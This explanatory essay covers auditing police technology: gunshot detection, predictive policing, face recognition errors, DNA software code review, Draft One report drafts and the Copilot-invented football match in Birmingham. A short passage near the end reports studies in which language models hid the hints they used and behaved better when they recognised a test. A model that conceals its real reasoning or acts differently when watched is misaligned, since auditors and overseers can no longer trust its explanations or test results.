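Police seem to reach gunfire sooner after a gunshot alert than after a 911 call. In New York, they arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Public data had suggested an advantage of about five minutes, but they compared alerts with 911 calls about all kinds of critical incidents, including robberies and burglaries.

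Faster arrival has not clearly made people safer. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire but doesn't reduce crime* summarises research by the criminologist Eric Piza in Kansas City and Chicago. Officers reached the scene sooner, but gun violence did not fall in either city and police were no more likely to solve shootings. Topper and Ferrazares also found no significant change in gun-related arrests or victims in Chicago. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, a 2026 article by its chief executive, cites Piza's finding of faster response but omits his findings on gun violence and solving shootings.

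The article also cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. About 17% of victims died overall, and the rate was about four percentage points lower where there were sensors. The estimate of 85 applies that difference to the 2,124 shootings in the covered areas in 2023. This is compatible with Piza's results, since faster help could save more victims even if the number of shootings stayed the same. But the Crime Lab estimated only about a three in four chance that the effect was real.

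That uncertainty matters because the possible benefit is so large. Chicago paid roughly $8.9 million a year, so saving 85 lives would have cost about $105,000 per life. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* stresses that an effect on homicides could be very small and difficult to measure. So a study that finds no significant fall in deaths doesn't prove that the system wasted money. But deaths from slower responses elsewhere would be just as hard to detect, and Topper and Ferrazares found that police dispatches to medical emergencies were delayed by nearly a minute.

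Chicago turned its sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, published in May 2026, found that responses to the most urgent calls, excluding gunshots, became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Mayor Brandon Johnson cited this figure as proof that police were doing better without the system, even as his administration considered other companies' bids for a similar one.

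SoundThinking objected that the project had compared summer with winter, and that responses had also become two minutes faster in areas that never had sensors. Both objections are fair. But the project also compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which deals with the seasons. Subtracting the improvement in areas that never had sensors leaves a smaller effect:

2.36 minutes − 1.10 minutes = 1.26 minutes

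This is well above the "near-zero effect" that SoundThinking said a proper comparison between years would show, but the company's other objections still hold. The project left out calls about gunshots, and it compared Chicago's most violent areas with much quieter ones. Violent crime also fell by 11% in the areas that had lost their sensors, and fewer emergencies would make police faster anyway. Still, responses slowed when Chicago turned the sensors on and sped up when it turned them off, which is better evidence than either change alone.

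### Why recorded crime is a poor yardstick

Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) reports that police in Washington, D.C., recorded 577 firearm assaults in 2011 and 614 in 2012, a rise of 6%. Sensors covering only part of the city registered 6,668 bursts of gunfire in 2011 and 5,385 in 2012, a fall of 19%. A test of a policy introduced in 2012 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

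A new tool can also change police records even if crime stays the same. When Durham, North Carolina, tried ShotSpotter, the number of gunshots police were notified of more than doubled in the pilot area. Anyone who judged the pilot by recorded gunfire would have wrongly concluded that the sensors caused more shootings.

Software that predicts where crime will happen has a worse version of this problem, because it learns from the same records that testers then use to check it. Suppose two streets each have 100 offences a year. Police patrol one heavily and record 40 of its offences, but they record only 20 on the other. The software predicts twice as much crime on the first street and sends more patrols there. The officers then record more offences there, which makes the prediction appear correct.

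A prediction can look accurate because officers sent to an area record crime they would otherwise have missed. Their presence can also deter crime, which makes a good prediction look like a false alarm. Both effects can occur together, and testers cannot separate them using crime records alone. The problem is worst for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession. Testers can reduce it by checking predictions against hospital admissions for gunshot wounds or surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime.

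Some researchers use predictions to study the police. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) discusses an algorithm that no police department had put into use, trained on Chicago's records of violent and property crime. Its developers concluded from their results that enforcement was biased between richer and poorer areas, and suggested moving patrols according to need.

The best-known check of place-based predictions is a 2023 analysis by The Markup, a US news organisation. It examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica's software made in 2018 for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. The analysis included only predictions for places that police had not patrolled at the time, so officers could not have prevented crimes there or found extra ones.

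This success rate is very low, but any small area is unlikely to have a burglary during a given shift, so the rate should be compared with what a map of last year's burglaries would have achieved. The Plainfield police also told The Markup that they had hardly used the predictions, so a study of whether crime fell after the city bought the software would have revealed almost nothing about the software. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking took over some of its staff and technology.

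### Whether officers catch the software's mistakes

Police forces often answer worries about errors by pointing out that an officer checks every match. Testers can check this claim by slipping wrong suggestions into officers' work and counting how many they accept:

Wrong acceptance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown

Another group of officers should judge the same cases without the software's suggestions. If 30% of officers accept a wrong name from the software, and 10% pick the same wrong name unaided, the suggestion accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. This difference measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

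The planted errors have to be realistic. Face recognition software tends to confuse people who look alike, so a test that used obviously different faces would make officers seem more careful than they are. The errors should also be rare, because people who expect mistakes look harder for them. If the test takes place during a live deployment, a supervisor has to step in before officers stop a member of the public because of a planted error.

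In the University of Essex study of live facial recognition deployments in London, officers rejected 16 of the system's 42 matches as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, and 14 of them turned out to be the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, human review caught only 16 of the 30 known errors.

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, studied how much weight professionals give to a machine's advice. They surveyed 1,019 people in the United States, including police officers, paralegals, lawyers and a few judges. In one experiment, participants estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another felony. They then received advice from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could change their estimate. The advice was the same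 whatever its source. The researchers measured its influence as:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 40%, receives advice of 60% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Most participants stayed closer to their own first estimate, but they gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than they gave the judge. A second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, did not differ significantly between the two.

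In another experiment, participants imagined being a judge deciding whether to let police search a suspect's home. The evidence was an identification by face recognition software, an eyewitness or an anonymous informant, and in each case the source was "75% (probable) sure". Support for the warrant was about 5% higher with the software than with the informant, and practically the same as with the eyewitness.

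People's stated views of algorithms poorly predicted how they used them. One participant didn't trust the algorithm's advice because "I have no idea what it's calculating", yet gave it more weight than other sources of advice. Another doubted that algorithms were reliable about human behaviour, but then changed their estimate to match the algorithm's exactly. A police force therefore can't rely on questionnaires or officers' assurances of scepticism to show that officers will question a match.

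Kennedy and colleagues did not test whether participants could tell good advice from bad, and their survey had none of the time pressure of police work. Their results show that professionals are willing to rely on software, but not how often this leads to mistakes.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how several people can fail to catch an error. In 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. The Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on an image from the shop's video, and the candidates included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A Detroit detective put his picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved an arrest warrant. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters,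 and held him for about 30 hours.

The lineup mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. The software had searched a huge collection of photographs for faces that resembled the thief's. A witness who then compares faces with the thief's is likely to choose the same lookalike, even if that person was nowhere near the shop. Evidence that Williams had been in the area, or had sold the watches, would have been an independent check on the match.

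Detroit's police repeated the mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. Face recognition software had flagged her as a possible match, and the victim had then picked her picture from a lineup. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. After a match, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they can hold a lineup. The department also agreed to train its officers on the technology's risks and to review every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

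An outside auditor can test whether officers follow these rules much more easily than whether they follow a general instruction to treat a match as a lead. The auditor can take a random sample of cases in which officers ran a face search and note when they obtained each piece of evidence. If officers obtained the first independent evidence after the lineup, they broke the rule, even if they arrested the right person.

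## Auditing the reasoning behind an output

A system can give the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose a risk model flags a man because his address in a poor neighbourhood raised his score, and he later commits a robbery. A test of results counts the flag as a success, although the same reason applies to all of his neighbours.

Auditing the reasoning behind an output means checking which inputs and steps led to it, and whether someone else can repeat those steps and reach the same answer. This matters most to a person facing a charge, because an error rate covers thousands of cases, and a defendant cannot tell from a rate of 1% whether their own case is one of the errors.

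How an auditor checks the reasoning behind an output depends on the software. An auditor can read a simple scoring formula on one page. A forensic program may be too long to read in full, but the auditor can run it again on the same evidence. Nobody can read a language model's billions of learned numbers as a list of reasons, so the auditor has to start from the text the model produced and work back to the evidence.

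### Scoring formulas

Here is an invented formula for flagging people as likely to be involved in violence. A score of 50 or more raises a flag.

Score = 8 × arrests in the past five years + 20 if under 25 + 6 × changes of address in the past two years

The auditor first asks why the formula includes each factor and where the data come from. A factor labelled "arrests", for example, may include arrests that never led to a charge. The auditor also recalculates some real scores by hand to check that the software applies the formula its maker described.

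The next step is to change one input at a time. Take a 22-year-old with two arrests and three changes of address:

| Change | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | Yes |
| No arrests | 38 | No |
| Aged 25 | 34 | No |
| No changes of address | 36 | No |

This person would not be flagged if they had a stable home. Extreme cases are also worth trying. A 24-year-old who has moved five times but never had contact with the police scores exactly 50, so the formula can flag somebody with no record.

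Outsiders can sometimes audit the reasoning behind a score without seeing the formula. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List was meant to find people at risk from gang violence. The city published the list's scores with the names removed, and in 2017 Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur of The New York Times used them to estimate how much each factor counted. They found that age had a large effect and gang membership had almost none.

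Some models have no weights to read. Durham police in England used a tool called HART to predict whether people in custody would reoffend. It combined the votes of 509 decision trees, each a long series of yes-or-no questions. An auditor can still test such a model by changing its inputs. If two inputs carry much the same information, removing only one may barely change the score even when the model relies on that information, so the auditor should also remove them together.

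HART's inputs included part of the person's postcode, which can stand in for race or poverty even when neither appears in the model. Changes of address can do the same in the invented formula. To find such stand-ins, the auditor checks how well each factor predicts race or income, then removes those that predict either well and scores everyone again.

Suppose the invented formula flags 1,000 people, 150 of whom later turn out to be involved in violence. The auditor removes changes of address from the formula, lowers the threshold so that it again flags 1,000 people, and finds that 148 of them are involved in violence. The factor added only two correct flags. If it also put 200 more people from poor areas on the list, it would be very hard to defend. If removing it had instead cut the correct flags from 150 to 90, the police would have a real argument for keeping it, and someone would have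 to decide whether the extra accuracy justified the unfairness.

The auditor needs to know people's race or income to do this. A police force that deletes those details from its data, perhaps to show that its model is neutral, makes the check much harder.

### Reading the code of forensic software

TrueAllele, a forensic program that interprets DNA mixtures, has about 170,000 lines of source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers run. Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company that makes it, estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all.

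A useful review focuses on the parts of the code that affect the disputed result. To identify them, the reviewer gets the exact version of the software used in the case, along with its design documents, test results, bug reports and change log. The reviewer then checks whether those parts correctly implement the developer's published method, since a sound method can still give wrong results if it is programmed incorrectly.

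A reviewer can re-run the case to see whether a problem affects the result. Probabilistic genotyping programs typically try possible explanations of the DNA at random, so the likelihood ratio varies slightly from run to run. The reviewer repeats the analysis to measure this variation, then changes the analyst's assumptions. If the ratio falls from a million to 100 when the reviewer assumes four contributors instead of three, the result depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors.

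A second program can be another check, but disagreement between the two doesn't prove that either is wrong. In a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, TrueAllele gave a match statistic of 189 billion and an older method gave 13,000. The older method ignored the heights of the peaks in the DNA data, which help show how much each person contributed. STRmix (2021), the maker of a rival program, defended TrueAllele on this point and called the comparison misleading.

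### Access to TrueAllele

The leading American ruling on code review came from a murder case. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Analysts could not interpret the DNA samples from the guns with ordinary methods, so prosecutors sent the data to Perlin's company, Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele software linked one of the accused men, Corey Pickett, to a revolver and a ski mask.

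New Jersey's courts had never ruled on TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted it. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics regarded the code as a trade secret, but offered to let a defence expert look at it under these conditions:

- A company representative would supervise and film the expert.
- The expert could take notes only by hand, and had to give them to the company afterwards.
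- Any breach would bring an automatic fine of $1,000,000.

The company later dropped the demand for the notes but kept most of the rest. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, objected that he would not be able to run the code, or consult biologists and statisticians by email. A reviewer who suspects a mistake needs to run the code to see whether the mistake changes the answer. Software that reads code could now make the review much faster, but a reviewer restricted to pen and paper could not use it.

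The trial judge refused the defence's request. In February 2021 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), reversed that decision. It held that a defendant facing evidence from novel DNA software can get the source code and development records under a protective order, a court order that keeps them confidential. The defendant must first show a "particularized need". To decide whether there is one, a judge considers:

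1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from experts
2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
4. anything else particular to the case.

The prosecution had relied on validation studies, but two computer scientists who advised the court, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, said that 35 of the 36 studies involved law enforcement agencies or current or former Cybergenetics staff. Upturn, a technology policy group, pointed out that none of the studies the company and the State cited had tested the version used in Pickett's case, because that version was newer than all of them.

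The ruling decided only what the defence could examine before the trial judge determined whether TrueAllele was reliable. Access to code does not mean that courts will exclude the results. In March 2025, after a hearing in another murder case, *State v. Caneiro*, the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude DNA evidence from two versions of STRmix.

### Whether code review finds errors

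At least one of the examples the Appellate Division gave to support its ruling is doubtful. The court wrote that analysts found coding errors in STRmix after the company had to reveal its source code. STRmix replied that code review had found none of the program's 14 known errors. Users or STRmix staff noticed three because results looked odd, and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. Outside experts had inspected the code three times and missed errors.

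The company has an interest in playing down its errors, but it says specifically how people found each group of them. It also disputes how serious the errors were. Heimdahl and Matthews told the court that one error had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia, and that 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios. STRmix says that laboratory analysts found this error while using the program, that the changes were minor, and that the laboratory corrected all 24 statements before the cases came to court.

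Prosecutors used similar evidence when they asked the court to reconsider. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that they cited a paper by John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, and his colleagues. Buckleton and his colleagues argue that testing normally reveals odd behaviour first, and that programmers then look for the cause in the code. Perlin, who said "Lawyers read, scientists test," made the same point.

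But the paper's own example, the Forensic Statistical Tool, partly supports the other side. New York City's medical examiner had used the program in thousands of cases. A federal judge made the city hand over the source code, and Adams found that the code did not carry out the method described in the program's validation studies. Heimdahl and Matthews told the New Jersey court that a hidden function tended to overstate the evidence of guilt. Buckleton and his colleagues call the function "minor and largely innocuous" and write that testing "rediscovered" it, which suggests that the code review had found it first.

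Even if the function rarely mattered, scientists and courts had been judging the program by an incorrect description. Testing alone might not reveal that, because a program can give plausible answers using a method nobody has described. Reviewers who only read the code can miss errors that separate calculations expose, as happened in the three inspections of STRmix. A good audit therefore needs code that the reviewer can read and run.

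### Cybercheck

Outsiders had neither Cybercheck's code nor the evidence behind its results. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck reports to police, claiming that they placed a suspect's devices or online profile near a crime scene using only public information on the internet. NBC News reported in 2024 that police had used the tool in thousands of cases, including murder cases. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified as an expert witness and put the tool's accuracy above 90%.

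Defence lawyers asked how the Cybercheck software produced its conclusions. An Ohio judge blocked one Cybercheck analysis after Mosher refused to disclose the method. A New York judge barred another because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted.

A software-generated claim about a phone's location is easy to check if the software's maker keeps records. The software's report should identify the device, the public source that recorded it and when the software collected that information. An investigator can then compare the claim with the phone company's records. If the software claims that a phone passed a private wireless router, it would also help to ask which public website recorded this, since ordinary websites do not collect that information.

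Police could have tested Cybercheck without seeing its code. Volunteers could have carried phones along routes that only the testers knew, and the company could have tried to work out where each phone had been. An accuracy figure means little without such a test, because in a real murder case nobody knows for certain where the suspect's phone was. A conviction does not confirm the location either, particularly if the jury relied on Cybercheck.

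### Text written by language models

A police report usually makes many separate claims, and the auditor has to check them one at a time. The sentence "He shouted and pushed her," for example, makes two. For each claim, the auditor marks the moment in the recording that supports it, or notes that there is none.

Even a low rate of unsupported statements affects many reports. If 1% of statements are unsupported and a report contains 20, then:

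Share of reports with at least one unsupported statement = 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

This assumes that errors are spread evenly. If most of them come from a few noisy recordings, fewer reports contain an error, but those reports contain several.

Auditors need a fairly large sample to measure the rate of unsupported statements. If they check 1,000 statements from 50 reports and find ten unsupported, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Between roughly 10% and 30% of reports would then contain at least one unsupported statement. Auditors should also grade the errors by seriousness, because a wrong car colour may be harmless in one case and decisive in another.

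Checking that every statement in a report is true can't reveal what the report leaves out, such as the fact that someone other than the suspect threw the first punch. To find omissions, a second person has to start from the recording and, before seeing the report, list everything that might help the suspect, such as a claim of self-defence, an alibi or a witness who describes someone else. The auditor then checks whether each item appears in the report.

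The auditor should also run the software several times on the same recording. If "he threatened her" appears in four of ten drafts, whether the report accuses him of a threat depends on more than the recording. Agreement between drafts does not prove that they are accurate, because the software may mishear the same word every time.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

Such an audit requires the software's original text. Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, uses only the speech on the body camera recording. The officer fills in bracketed gaps, signs a statement that they have reviewed the text and copies it into the police records system. In a July 2025 investigation, EFF found that the original draft was not kept after this step.

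An Axon product manager said in a public discussion that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use word processors don't have to save every draft either.

Unlike an officer's own first draft, a draft by Draft One is a machine's account of what people said. Comparing it with the final report is the most direct way to see what the machine got wrong and whether the officer noticed. Suppose a final report says that a suspect agreed with an officer's accusation, when the suspect may only have said "yeah" to show that he was listening. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the software or the officer recorded this as agreement, and an officer who lied could blame the software.

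The remaining logs recorded only when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. An auditor could use them to measure how quickly officers signed. An officer who signs a long report a minute after generating it has probably not checked it, but a longer delay doesn't show whether the officer corrected anything.

The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could do so because it required a disclosure in each report. A search for the product's name returned more than 3,000 reports from about four months. If each report had 20 statements and 1% of all the statements were unsupported, around 550 reports would contain at least one unsupported statement. The real rate of unsupported statements could be much higher or lower.

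Axon could identify reports written with Draft One more easily than its customers could. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their Draft One reports for a journalist, a company representative wrote that Axon tracked the reports internally, and exported the list.

California has since required police to keep the first draft of a report written with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Every page of such a report must name the program and carry a notice that AI wrote it "either fully or in part", according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must also sign the report.

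California police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. The audit trail must identify the person who created the report and the video or audio it was based on, according to the California Senate. Draft One, as EFF described it in July 2025, could not have met these requirements. Utah's weaker law requires a disclaimer and the officer's confirmation that the report is accurate, according to EFF, which praises California for also requiring police to keep the draft.

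California's law still leaves gaps. It defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI", which does not clearly cover a second version that an officer generates because they dislike the first. This could matter if the two versions differ on whether someone made a threat. Lawmakers also narrowed the audit-trail duties shortly before the final vote (California Legislature, *SB 524*, 2025). An auditor would need the footage and the model's version, settings and instructions to repeat a run.

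Those instructions may soon differ between police agencies. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred style from its officers' usual edits. The company presents these preferences as matters of wording and format, but wording can change meaning. If officers in one agency habitually replace "he walked away" with "he fled", future drafts might use "he fled" from the start. An auditor would therefore need to see the learned rules too. The plan also weakens the case for discarding drafts, because software can hardly learn from officers' edits without comparing the text before and after.

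### The football match that never happened

West Midlands Police in England learned how hard it is to trace an error without such records. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham was deciding whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. The police recommended a ban, mainly because of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. On 16 October the committee advised Aston Villa not to give the visiting fans any tickets.

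After public criticism, the committee asked for the evidence in writing so it could reconsider the matter. The report it received on 24 October described Maccabi's latest match in the UK as a game against West Ham in November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

Anyone could have discovered this by checking a fixture list, but finding out where the match had come from took much longer. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that it was the result of "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the information had come from a Google search. But another person at the force told government inspectors that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence on 12 January.

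The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before he spoke, although others in the force knew by 6 January. The use of Copilot was unauthorised. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI weeks before the error. A source note beside the claim would have settled the matter on the first day.

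Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police in England and Wales, checked the written report against official Dutch documents and interviews with Dutch police commanders. His letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccuracies. They include:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place |
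| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

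Tracing the claims also showed that seven of the eight inaccuracies made the disorder in Amsterdam, or the fans' part in it, look worse. Careless mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment.

AI did not cause all of these errors. Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption", and people may have misunderstood or exaggerated other claims. An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police after turning them into an email, so the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

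The original ban came eight days before the report, so the fictitious match did not cause it. However, the Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October, sent before the ban, contained some questionable information from an AI search. Copilot may therefore have influenced the decision more than the West Ham error suggests. The force had a system for checking intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had not gone through it.

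### What a model's own explanation is worth

If an investigator asks a language model why it wrote something, it will usually give a sensible answer, but that answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the first output. Anthropic, an AI company, tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. Models often used a hint to choose their answer but usually didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

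Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead, because recent models often identify a situation as a possible test. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that this can make them behave better. Auditors should therefore use real recordings where they can, and make any planted cases hard for both the software and the officers to distinguish from real ones.

Police and software makers can reply that the reasoning behind an output does not matter if someone checks the output against the evidence. For drafted reports, this is largely right. The inspectors in Birmingham did not need to understand Copilot to establish that Maccabi had never played that match. An officer who has time to review the body camera footage can likewise correct a draft without knowing how the model wrote it.

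The reply is much weaker for risk scores. If a model gives someone a high chance of shooting another person within a year, no recording or document can confirm that probability when the score is produced. If the person shoots nobody, the score may still have been reasonable, because a high chance is not a certainty. Checking the outcomes of everyone with a similar score shows whether the scores are accurate on average, but not whether this person's score depended on a false arrest record or a postcode in a poor area. An auditor has to examine the inputs and the calculation to find that out.

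Checking outputs also fails when they omit important evidence. The detective in Oklahoma City who uses Longeye can play back and judge any jail call the software finds. But if the software misses a call in which somebody else admits to the murder, she has no output to check.

An auditor can estimate this risk by listening to a random sample of the calls that the software passed over. Even if a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, up to about 1% of the calls passed over could still be relevant. In a case with 5,000 such calls, as many as 50 relevant ones could remain unheard.

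## Certifying a system against a standard

A laboratory's report on its DNA software can run to more than 50 pages, and few judges or police buyers have time to work through one. A certificate is a quicker way for them to find out whether the software meets a standard.

Certification starts with a standards body, which usually asks a committee of people from the field to write the requirements. An assessor, which may be an outside body, the buyer or the maker, then checks the evidence against each requirement. If the system passes, the certificate should name the version, the purpose and the conditions it covers. It should lapse on a fixed date or when somebody changes something that could affect the results.

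It is easy to confuse a product certificate with accreditation or validation:

| | What somebody checks | Who usually decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a product | Whether one version meets a standard | A certifying body or the maker | The police use it for something else |
| Accrediting a laboratory | Whether its staff and procedures are good enough for a given kind of test | A national accreditation body | The standard it works to is weak |
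| Validating a method | Whether the software works with this laboratory's staff, equipment and samples | The laboratory | A case involves a kind of sample that nobody tested |

The United States relies mainly on validation to check DNA software. No outside body has to certify a program before a laboratory buys it, so when a court hears that the software "complies with the standard," the claim usually refers to tests that the laboratory or the maker ran.

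### How a likelihood ratio works

A small example shows how much a likelihood ratio depends on assumptions. Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places on the genome where people differ. At each place a person has at most two variants, one from each parent, and these appear as peaks on a chart.

Suppose a swab from a knife holds DNA from the victim and one other person. At one of these places, the software works out that the other person has either variants A and B or two copies of A. The first possibility explains the heights of the peaks four times as well, so the software gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The suspect has A and B, as do 10% of the population. Another 5% have two copies of A.

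LR = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 8.9

The number before the division sign measures how well the suspect fits the data, and the part in brackets measures how well a random stranger would fit on average.

The software then multiplies the ratios from all the places. Ten places like this one would give a ratio of about 3 billion, which is how juries come to hear such enormous figures. Mistakes multiply too, so if a wrong assumption doubled the ratio at each of the ten places, the final figure would be about a thousand times too high.

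Even if a ratio of 1,000 is correct, the suspect may still be unlikely to have handled the knife. If 10,000 people were equally likely to have handled it before the test, the chance that the suspect did is now 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,999), or about 9%. The chance is low because a group that large probably includes several other people who would fit just as well.

The analyst estimates the number of contributors by counting peaks. Six peaks at one place mean at least three people. But people can share variants, and faint peaks can disappear, so analysts often count too few people. Relatives make this harder because they share more variants than strangers do.

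### What the American standard requires

The main US standard for probabilistic genotyping software is ASB 018, *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), from the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). A subcommittee of OSAC, a body that NIST runs to develop forensic standards, wrote the draft, and a committee of the board revised it.

Under the standard, each laboratory's own tests must address:

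- accuracy, meaning whether the software gives the expected ratio for simple samples that someone can also calculate another way
- sensitivity, meaning whether it supports the presence of people who did contribute
- specificity, meaning whether it supports the absence of people who did not
- precision, meaning how much the ratio varies when the laboratory runs the same data again.

The samples must represent the casework the laboratory intends to do, and some must contain damaged DNA or very little DNA. The laboratory must also record the settings it uses for each analysis, so that an outsider can repeat it.

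These topics are sensible, but the standard sets no pass mark for any of them. It also sets no minimum number of tests and requires only "sufficient studies". When the developer changes the software, the laboratory decides whether to test it again, and may instead record a reason for not doing so. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the documents that show conformance, and this approval does not expire.

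The standard only advises laboratories that were already using probabilistic genotyping software to review their old tests. The AAFS Standards Board's record of comments on a draft, *ASB Standard 018, Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2018), includes a complaint that this did not go far enough.

A laboratory can also adopt the standard in part. For 18 months, until May 2025, the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* listed two provisions as not yet implemented at the state public safety department's laboratory in Austin. One appears to be the clause on documenting tests so that third parties can examine them, and the other the clause on approving the evidence of conformance. A judge told only that the laboratory had "implemented ASB 018" would not have known that two provisions were missing.

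### Five reports that could all pass

To find out how much the standard rules out, Jin and colleagues examined five validation reports, totaling more than 280 pages, for versions of STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each came from laboratories in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida.

The researchers turned each mandatory requirement into a question and resolved every doubt in the laboratories' favor. For example, they accepted a test on two samples as "sufficient" if it captured at least one source of variation. All five reports could then count as compliant, although three predated the standard and only Maryland's laboratory claimed to comply with it. Laboratories could therefore meet the standard without changing their practices.

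The most serious gap is that none of the five reports ruled out any type of sample based on the errors found, even though validation should show a laboratory which samples to refuse. Some reports did set a range of ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that the laboratory would report as inconclusive. This prevents weak results from misleading a jury, but it doesn't catch a false ratio of a million, which falls outside the range.

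The reports also rarely defined failure in advance. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly included people at rates of up to 1.3% and wrongly excluded them at rates of up to 16%. The report concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but the laboratory had never stated what rate would be too high, so almost any result could have led to the same conclusion.

The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories also gave the software the true number of contributors, which they knew because they had made the test mixtures themselves. Analysts working on a real case have to estimate that number. New York's laboratory used its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The software's results then wrongly suggested that some contributors' DNA was not in the sample.

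New York's report argued that a trained analyst would notice odd results and correct them. This may be true, but the laboratory did not test it. It could have done so by planting wrong results among the correct ones.

The amount of testing also varied greatly. New York tested its newer version on 40 five-person mixtures for sensitivity and specificity, and Maryland used 17. Even if the software had made no errors on those 17, it could still fail on up to about 16% of such mixtures. Maryland measured precision on a single four-person sample. Palm Beach did not measure the precision of its new version separately and relied partly on its tests of an older one.

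The standard is also unclear about how much of the work a laboratory has to do itself. A memo in Colorado's report says that ESR, the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. If ESR's staff also chose the numbers of contributors, the tests did not show how well Colorado's analysts would do.

### How much weight the study can bear

Five reports are a small sample. The researchers estimate that about 100 exist for STRmix alone, but the public collection they searched contained only these five. Laboratories that publish their reports may be more or less careful than others. The five also resemble one another partly because STRmix's developers supply a template, so the findings may not apply to other programs.

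The researchers read the standard as leniently as possible to see what it would allow. A strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. They also studied documents, and a laboratory may set limits in its operating manual that do not appear in its validation report.

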